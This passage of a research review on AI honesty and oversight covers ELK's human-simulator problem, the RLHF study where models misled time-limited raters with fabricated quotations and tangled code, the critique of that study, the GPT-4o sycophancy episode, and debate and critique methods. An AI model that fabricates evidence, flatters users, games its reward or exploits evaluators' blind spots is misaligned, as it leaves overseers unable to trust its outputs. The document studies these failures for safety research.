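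A penalty on computation has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason from the video again. But if the training questions are easy for people, this reasoning takes little computation, and consulting a vast predictor may take more. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the others. They leave open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions could make translation take less computation than simulation.

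Developers could also penalise a reporter for depending on what people see. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that needs the video may be dishonest, while the translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens. This penalty can fail if a thief fakes the camera feed before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The predictor then works out that nobody will notice a theft before it works out whether there is one. A dishonest reporter can answer at that point that the diamond is safe, so it relies on less of the computation than the translator does.

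Consistency checks compare answers across many situations. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but only one leaves a visible clue. A human simulator reports only that one, and people might notice the pattern. The counterexample is a reporter that simulates people applying the checks and chooses answers that would pass. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But finding them could take more computation than answering honestly, so they don't consider this counterexample conclusive either.

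In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, with $274,000 awarded including honourable mentions. One winning proposal starts from a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen rises between two frames, so the video no longer shows it. The translator's answers about the ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, but the simulator's answer changes suddenly, so developers could penalise such jumps. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would jump too.

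Another winning proposal trains a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor is simple enough that translating what it knows is easier than simulating a human, and each later reporter needs only a small adjustment. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires an entirely new way of modelling the world. Adding a human simulator for the new part could then be easier than learning a second translation.

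### Asking for a better evaluator than any in training

Some entrants suggested training a model on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators. If each label is marked with the evaluator who gave it, developers can later ask for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator than any in the series. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may learn only how the labels were produced. There would then be no reason to expect it to behave well when asked about an evaluator who never existed.

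In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this idea. A language model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were correct. Each prompt also described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for disagreeing and s points for agreeing, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. When later tested with a prompt describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average across nine runs, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The model learned to use the descriptions in six of the nine runs.

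The experiment is easier than the SmartVault problem in that its training included evaluators who rewarded the truth. Whenever s was below 1, the truthful answer earned more than agreement. In the hard SmartVault cases, no available evaluator rewards the truth. Harris and colleagues therefore show that a model can learn to use a description of its evaluator, but not that it can extrapolate past the limits of every evaluator in its training.

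### Looking for truth inside the model

Another approach avoids human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes two versions of each question, one answered "yes" and the other "no". It then trains a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations the probability that each answer is true. Training pushes the two probabilities to add up to 100% and be far from 50%, without using labels for which answer is right. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own direct answers. They also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

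Properties other than truth also pass this test. If a character in the prompt has an opinion on every statement, "the character agrees" also takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues showed that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency requirement, and that in practice the method tends to find whichever feature is most prominent. They expected later methods to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character believes. The human simulator is a case of this problem, with the evaluator as the character. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately to remove distracting features.

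A newer method has the model itself label a whole set of examples. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues search for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On small training sets, models trained on these labels matched models trained on the correct ones. The researchers also tested guessing bloggers' gender from their writing, which language models do much better than people. Weak human labels failed to bring out the models' full ability on this task. This is encouraging, because the human labels were the limitation. But when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because it can only find a concept that the model already associates with the task.

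*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. In this theory, choosing the most coherent set of answers is equivalent to choosing the set with the shortest description, when the model's original training determines what counts as short. If so, the method is a version of ARC's complexity penalty and should share its weakness. It would find the truth only when the truth is simpler for the model to describe than the alternatives, including what people would say.

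*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It used datasets that resemble real use more closely than the usual benchmarks. One contained public statements with separate labels for truth and political leaning, and most methods meant to sort the statements by truth sorted them by leaning instead. Other datasets consisted almost entirely of correct examples, or mixed mathematics with political claims that have no factual answer. No method was reliable on any of these datasets, including a probe trained on easy, labelled comparisons of numbers in the hope that it would generalise. Combining methods only partly helped.

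Canavan and colleagues also scored the unsupervised probes generously. Such a probe separates statements into two groups without indicating which group is true, and they used whichever reading scored better. But they used Llama 3.1 models from 2024 without step-by-step reasoning, and truth may be more prominent in newer models. Developers can measure how prominent it is on questions with known answers, but on questions beyond human ability they would have to assume that the same feature still tracks the truth.

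### What the argument proves

The SmartVault argument shows that an evaluator's labels cannot by themselves favour honest answers over the answers the evaluator would believe, however many labels there are and whatever score is computed from them. Training for honesty therefore restricts a system's answers directly only where the evaluator is competent. Elsewhere, the answers depend on how the training generalises. Testing a system on questions with known answers cannot distinguish an honest system from a human simulator, because a human simulator also answers correctly wherever people do.

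The argument does not show that training produces human simulators. ARC's counterexamples describe possible situations that nobody has observed. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues likewise concludes only that a method "may" produce a simulator, and it assumes that the method does not favour any one of several equally capable systems, whereas real training does. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules first, which would favour honesty if the system's concepts resemble human ones and translation is easy. They also cite experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its mistakes but copied others.

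The earlier theorem on learnable mistakes implies that predictable mistakes in the labels are worse than a tie. Random mistakes matter less because a system cannot learn to reproduce them, so the severity of the problem depends largely on which kind human raters make.

Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case. He and his colleagues thought several of their penalties already dealt with the simplest version of the human simulator, and they expected significant progress by the end of 2022.

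### ARC's later research

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved away from training reporters. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an undated post from after May 2025, gives one member's account of the current plan. The researchers want to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analysing its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, instead of sampling its behaviour. Their central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that every type of network has an estimator of this kind that does at least as well, on average over random networks, as running the network on sample inputs. They have found one that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights and random inputs.

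Trained networks are not random, so the researchers hope to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. Any fact the model learned would then also be available to the estimator, so a harmful plan could not rely on knowledge the overseer lacked. This would address the cause of the SmartVault problem without requiring the model to answer questions honestly. The author admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.

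Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the agenda closest to the SmartVault problem. It would determine whether an outcome looks good for the usual reasons or because somebody has hacked the cameras. The author says that nobody has stated this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

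## Training on human approval: the 2024 experiment and its failed replication

The SmartVault argument shows that training on people's verdicts can favour answers that only look right, but not how much this happens in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained language models on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. People approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were correct about as often as before. In December 2025, a second team published a critique of the set-up and a partial rerun with the opposite result.

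### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is true correctness. The human reward is the verdict of a person working under a time limit. The training reward is a cheaper, automatic proxy for the human reward, so it shares the weaknesses of human judgment. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that a model can learn to exploit these weaknesses, raising both the training reward and the human reward while true correctness stays the same.

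Fooling human evaluators is a more worrying failure than fooling the training reward alone. In earlier experiments, models often produced outputs that got high automatic scores but that any person would reject, such as barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training also produces outputs that people wrongly approve, even when no one prompts or trains the model to deceive.

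The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answers in advance. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 separately against two reward models. One was specific to the task and had been trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, while the other was general and had been trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' responses.

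The second task was programming. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on problems from the APPS dataset. Each problem came with about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs in a pilot study. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. So in training, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

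For the final evaluation, 35 raters judged the reading answers and 10 judged the programs. The reading raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per item. The program raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per item and could run the program on their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts, hid which outputs came from the trained model, and made sure nobody judged the same question twice. They sampled 250 questions from each dataset, and the human study took 150 hours.

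### More approval for the same accuracy

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The table also gives the raters' overall error rate and their false-pass rate, which covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
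| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-pass rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the set-up with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as an example. That is enough to work out where the extra approvals came from. Raters make two kinds of error, approving wrong answers and rejecting right ones. If A is the share of answers they approve, E the share they misjudge and C the share that is correct, then

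share wrong and approved = (A + E − C) / 2.

This share rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Wrong answers therefore account for almost all of the 9.4-point gain in approval.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Since only about half of the answers were right, raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so their approval had become slight evidence against an answer. In programming, raters still limited the model's choices, but less than before. The false-pass rate among failing programs rose from 29.6%, which removes about 1.8 bits of choice, to 47.9%, which removes about 1.1.

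Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible or tired raters could explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model's outputs. The programmers spent slightly longer on these outputs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters' written comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often poor; for instance, some began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up a quotation full of statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

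The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure let the rater find the mistake. The trained model also made fewer obvious errors, such as reading past the end of a list, which raters looked for first.

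Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false-pass rate rose much less than under the imitation rewards. This suggests that flaws in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong outputs more convincing.

Looking inside the model did not help detect its misleading outputs. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had been nearly perfect at detecting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code in response to a trigger. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing. It may have failed because a model can produce a misleading program without representing it as misleading, but the experiment does not establish this.

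### A rerun with the missing passages restored

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll began *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) as an attempt to build on the experiment. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model and got a similar result in simulation, with the training reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so they inspected the code.

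Chandna and colleagues found two serious problems with the reading task. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the passage, so it could judge arguments only by whether they sounded right. The model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that about 86–88% did not. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passages, so its judgement is probably fairly reliable.

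In most cases, the model could not work out the answer and the reward model could not have recognised it. Guessing and inventing a persuasive quotation was about the best the model could do. Chandna and colleagues regard these as bugs that no competent developer would leave in a real training run. They conclude that the experiment, though presented as a test of standard practice, was not one, and that it probably exaggerates the effect.

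In their own rerun, they gave the full passage to both the model in training and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and told the model to reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to tell it to distrust quotations that did not match the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The training curve in their appendix goes from 36% to 70%, probably because early responses were often unfinished. The training reward and true correctness now improved together.

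According to their critics, Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were intrinsic to the design, because people who evaluate AI outputs in practice also have limited information and time. The first author added that human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the full passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, such as checked quotations and, in some conditions, a debate between two models. They also object that the paper by Wen and colleagues never mentions these features of its design. That is not quite fair about the reward models, because an appendix lists their inputs, which do not include the passage. But few readers would have understood from this list that the reward models lacked the information to determine which answers were right.

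The reply has some force if the experiment is read as a study of training with badly informed evaluators. Such evaluators exist, and the raters did make mistakes, even if the training was unusual. The reply is a much weaker defence of the paper's claim to have studied "standard, innocuous practices", because a developer who trains a model to answer questions about a document would normally show it the document.

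### How much the rerun settles

Chandna and colleagues showed that the trained model became more accurate, but they ran no human study, so they did not show that its remaining mistakes were easy to spot. Suppose the false-pass rate had still jumped from 46.7% to 70.2%. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, wrong answers that raters approved would have fallen from about 24 to about 20 per 100 answers. Users would be better off overall, even though the wrong answers would be more convincing than before.

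Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three set-ups, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. The task-specific reward model wasn't given the passages either, so the same criticism applies to it, but nobody has tested the effect of including them. The programming result is somewhat more reliable, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward for passing two easy tests reflected something real about each program. But Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain the programming model, so the size of this distortion is unknown.

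The rerun had changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran another test. They kept the new model and instructions, but again shortened the passages for the model in training and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking, in which the training reward rose while correctness fell, did not return. Missing passages were therefore not enough to cause the original pattern, and something about the older model or its instructions must have contributed. In their summary, the researchers still attribute the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this test justifies. Their more modest conclusion, that the original effect is fragile, is better supported.

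Together, these runs suggest, though neither team says so, that training on approval improves correctness when the evaluator can see what settles the question, and does little for it otherwise. Restoring the passage made many uncheckable answers checkable, and the same kind of training then made the model's answers more accurate.

This inference rests on very few runs. The further test also withheld the whole passage from the reward model and most of it from the model in training, so it cannot show which loss mattered. In Wen and colleagues' control run, which presumably used the same shortened passages, correctness rose when the reward was based on the right answers. A well-informed evaluator may therefore help even when the model sees little of the passage, although the model may also have picked up superficial patterns in the questions.

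The rerun is also the easy case for a developer, because the missing evidence was an existing document that only had to be included. In the SmartVault problem, nobody has equivalent evidence to include. A reward model that never sees the passage is in much the same position as people who see only the camera feed, and a model that learns to satisfy that reward model behaves like the human simulator.

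In two other experiments, misleading output increased when the reward measured people's reactions. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked, including "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. The increases were smaller on a political neutrality benchmark, roughly 4 to 10%.

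*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) goes further, rewarding models only for how much they changed someone's belief. Misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. Training with explicit guidance about strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took account of the means of persuasion made the models both better behaved and more persuasive. Models could therefore score well without misleading people, and developers who can recognise bad methods can train against them.

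### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and that this has already happened in deployed products. But those cases involved feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from the verdicts of paid annotators. Annotators are instructed to look for the correct answer, whereas a user may press a thumbs-up button just because they are pleased.

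OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

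The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the new reward. Other possible causes include changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode is weaker evidence about cause than the laboratory studies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains the mechanism formally and gives conditions that link a bias in preference data to a shift in the trained model's behaviour.

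Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, which mostly looked good, and let a small group of users try the new version, which they seemed to like. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

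Relying on those numbers was risky because training had already rewarded the model partly for what users liked, so the user trial was not an independent test. The expert testers' impressions were separate evidence because nobody had trained the model on them. The testers did notice something.

This case differs greatly from the 2024 experiment. No ground truth exists for most of these conversations, so nobody can calculate a false-pass rate. Many users were judging whether they liked a response, and they probably judged that correctly, so they were not necessarily wrong about any fact. But they could not easily see from a single pleasant reply that the model was agreeing with everybody. OpenAI recognised the pattern within days, once it could watch early use and collect reactions at scale. That speed is reassuring, but it depended on the flaw being conspicuous and on the company being able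 to withdraw the update.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat such problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing. These measures make sycophancy easier to check for but do less about flaws that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything.

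### Honest plans that people wrongly approve

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argues that people could approve terrible plans even if the AI suggesting them never deceives anyone. He considers a proposal in which an AI suggests plans, tells people honestly what the plans would do, and leaves the final decision to them. Training on human approval makes the plans attractive, and some separate method guarantees that the AI does not try to deceive.

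His reason is that true statements, presented in the right order, can convince people of too many things. The AI doesn't need to have manipulative thoughts for this to happen, because training that keeps the plans people approve of will select plans that appeal to their blind spots.

Steiner distinguishes mistakes about a plan's results from mistakes about how a plan makes later decisions. King Midas made a mistake about results. He did want more gold, and nobody lied to him, but he overlooked what would happen to his food. Real omissions would be less obvious. People may forget to ask about an effect they would immediately recognise as important, or judge a plan by respectable measures that leave out much of what they care about.

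The other kind of mistake is to approve a procedure without seeing where it leads, as people may do when a plan includes a step such as "learn more about the world, then use this procedure to decide what to do next". Steiner worries about procedures under which an AI repeatedly revises its goals until it settles on goals that have little to do with what people originally valued. Many starting points could lead to the same end, so people's original values would hardly affect the outcome.

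One difficulty for this argument is explaining what makes a plan bad if well-informed people approve it. Steiner answers that present approval is only one source of evidence about what people value, alongside their behaviour, later judgements, considered reflection and the views of their community. These usually agree, so approval is normally a good guide. But a search for plans that win approval can find the unusual ones that people approve even though all the other evidence counts against them. In the terms used earlier, such a plan is honest and it passes, but it lies outside the honest and helpful set because it does not really serve the people who asked for it.

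A commenter objected that people with an honest and very capable AI could protect themselves by asking it which questions they would regret asking, or which precautions would keep its advice from harming them. Another commenter replied that an AI that never misleads anyone is impossible, because every statement moves some of the listener's beliefs closer to the truth and others further away. The AI would have to avoid misleading people in ways that matter to them, which requires understanding what they value. Asking about regret may still help, but only if the AI's honesty already includes much of the judgement that people hoped to supply by approving its plans.

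Steiner concedes that he is criticising a simplified plan, since nobody in AI safety intends to solve deception and then optimise for approval without further safeguards. He also admits that many people would use an honest AI only for modest improvements to their own lives, where a bad plan does limited damage. His argument applies most strongly to ambitious plans that people cannot reverse, and many of the plans that worry him are of this kind. By contrast, OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within about a day of deciding to.

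## Helping human judges with debate and critiques

Developers can make an evaluator more competent by supplying missing evidence, as Chandna and colleagues did in their rerun. AI systems may also be able to make human evaluators more competent by helping them check other AI systems' outputs. If this help improves as quickly as the systems do, the share of outputs that people can't check won't necessarily grow.

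### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Jan Leike bases much of this hope on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay about OpenAI's plans, he points out that football fans can tell who is winning and that shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it.

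That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same papers regardless of quality. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee is right, since reviewers can make the same mistakes.

Leike acknowledges exceptions. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also warns that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, somebody who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss it. If a program is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding a flaw its author has hidden.

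John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the principle holds mainly for problems whose solutions are easy to check. A counterexample from computer science is that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that this disagreement explains most of the difference between his views and Paul Christiano's. He takes Christiano to believe that checking solutions is generally easy, which would let people delegate almost anything.

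If it isn't obvious that a program will stop, people can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Rejecting outputs they can't check also excludes good programs that are hard to understand, and it does not help when an author has disguised a problem so that the program seems obviously fine.

Evaluation can also be easier than generation and still be too hard for the evaluator. If a plan takes 10,000 hours to write and 1,000 to check, evaluation is ten times easier than generation, but an evaluator with 12 hours will still miss most of what is wrong. The false-pass rate depends on whether people catch the failures in the time they have. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei makes the more modest claim that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. This is clearly true, but it doesn't establish how many important tasks are like sudoku.

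### Critiques from another system

People can check more if they don't have to find every flaw themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a model that writes an entire code base. Human reviewers would miss many subtle bugs, but if a second model pointed to a suspected bug, they could much more easily tell whether it was real.

Leike reports an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws with the help of model-written critiques than they did unassisted. The model was no better than people at the task, and the task was not hard for people, so the result may partly reflect careless reviewing.

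Critiques are most useful when they identify a real flaw. When a critic reports no flaw, people learn less, because the critic may have missed one or may have found one and not reported it. Leike and his colleagues tried to measure the second possibility by comparing how well a model could recognise flawed answers with how well its critiques exposed the flaws. The difference was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models grew larger.

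Wentworth's objection matters less if people can always recognise a flaw once somebody points it out. Contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code are mild evidence that people can, since they quickly understand at least some of the tricks once they hear an explanation. But these examples are a biased sample, because if a flaw were too difficult to explain to anyone, nobody could convincingly present it as a counterexample.

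### How debate works

A system that critiques answers could mislead people by criticising a correct one if no other system replies. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting a second system reply. Two equally capable systems take turns arguing for opposite answers to a question and attacking each other's arguments. A weaker judge, usually a person, then decides which answer is right, and developers reward the winner. They hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

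Debate could make more outputs checkable. Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 payments, and the judge has time to look up only one payment. The first system gives a subtotal for each half of the list. If its total is wrong but its subtotals add up to that total, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The second system picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and the first divides that half again. After ten divisions they disagree about a single payment, which the judge looks up. By checking ten small additions and one payment, the judge can reject a false total for the whole list.

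The honest system has to know which half is wrong at every step, and the judge has to decide the final point correctly. Experiments with people have mostly tested whether the judge can do this.

### Early experiments with hidden evidence

The first experiments used reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used for training. Short debates did not help the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a passage that the judge could not see. Debate worked better in this setup than "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

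Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of hidden passage in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debates between language models made human judges substantially more accurate and also helped weaker models acting as judges. More persuasive debaters improved the results further. Under consultancy, by contrast, stronger models made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with these models more often whether the models were right or wrong.

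These judges lacked the passage, and a debater could supply much of what they were missing by telling them what it said. A judge who has all the evidence but cannot understand it has a different problem. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judges, though their judges were language models, not people. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

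### What people contributed to earlier successes

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an imperfect model before answering questions. These people did better than either the model alone or people without its help, which suggested that they could tell when the model was wrong.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest a less encouraging explanation, that people may often have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a second set of data, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations should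 have led to more correct answers.

This strategy can succeed without any evaluation. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 30, including 9 that the model gets wrong. If the person answers those 30 and copies the model on the rest, they score 79. A later model answers 90 correctly, including all 30 that the person knows. The person now adds nothing and misses all ten of the model's mistakes. The earlier advantage came from the person knowing answers that the model didn't, and it disappears as models learn more.

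The message counts do not prove that this happened, because difficult questions probably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. On reading comprehension questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, so something else must explain the gains there. Still, an experiment in which people know things the model does not is a poor guide to supervising a model that knows more than they do.

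### Two attempts to help people catch a model's mistakes

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it was usually, but not always, right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with the model. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers. Those who had read the arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

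People missed most of the model's mistakes, which is not apparent from the overall score. The model's direct answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all. People reached the right answer on 72 of these, so they failed to reject the wrong answer 62.5% of the time. The overall accuracy implies that they accepted the model's right answers about 82% of the time. In the terms used earlier, a is about 0.82 and b is about 0.63, so a person's approval multiplied the odds that the model was right by only about 1.3, raising the probability from 75% to about 80%.

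Even that may overstate how well the oversight worked. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and never clearly contradicted itself afterwards. In 40 others, people caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. These are real examples of oversight, but a model that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive would have fewer contradictions for people to find.

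Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation, but it is what one would expect if debate makes people less inclined to defer to the model.

The second experiment gave people much more time and let them do research online. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes per question. Everyone saw the model's answer and reasoning. Half also received questions, written by the same model, that they could research to check the answer.

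| Group | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | about half of 106 | 74% | 4 points |
| Model's answer and research questions | about half of 106 | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research without AI | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions made no significant difference overall. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the questions did slightly worse than those who did not. The questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would usefully guide a non-expert. A better assistant might have helped more.

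The ten people without AI are too few to support firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who saw the model's answers. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Most people with access to the model scored close to its own 75%, as they would if they usually deferred to it.

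Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A long answer usually contains some true statements, and people may have become more confident in its conclusion each time they confirmed one.

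These results also cast doubt on consultancy as a baseline. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, people who always defer to it score 50%, which is easy to beat. A real model argues for the answer it considers right, so people who always defer to it are as accurate as the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had beaten this stricter baseline with human judges and a modern frontier model. Their own experiments tested only simple forms of help, not a full debate.

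### Debates before human judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested full debates in which judges had to overcome mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three turns of at most 100 words each. The five experiments included 507 human participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the subject.

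Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is good evidence that debate corrected some mistakes, but weaker evidence that it works better than consultancy. The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 92 and 80 people, and in groups that small the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started with more mistakes to correct.

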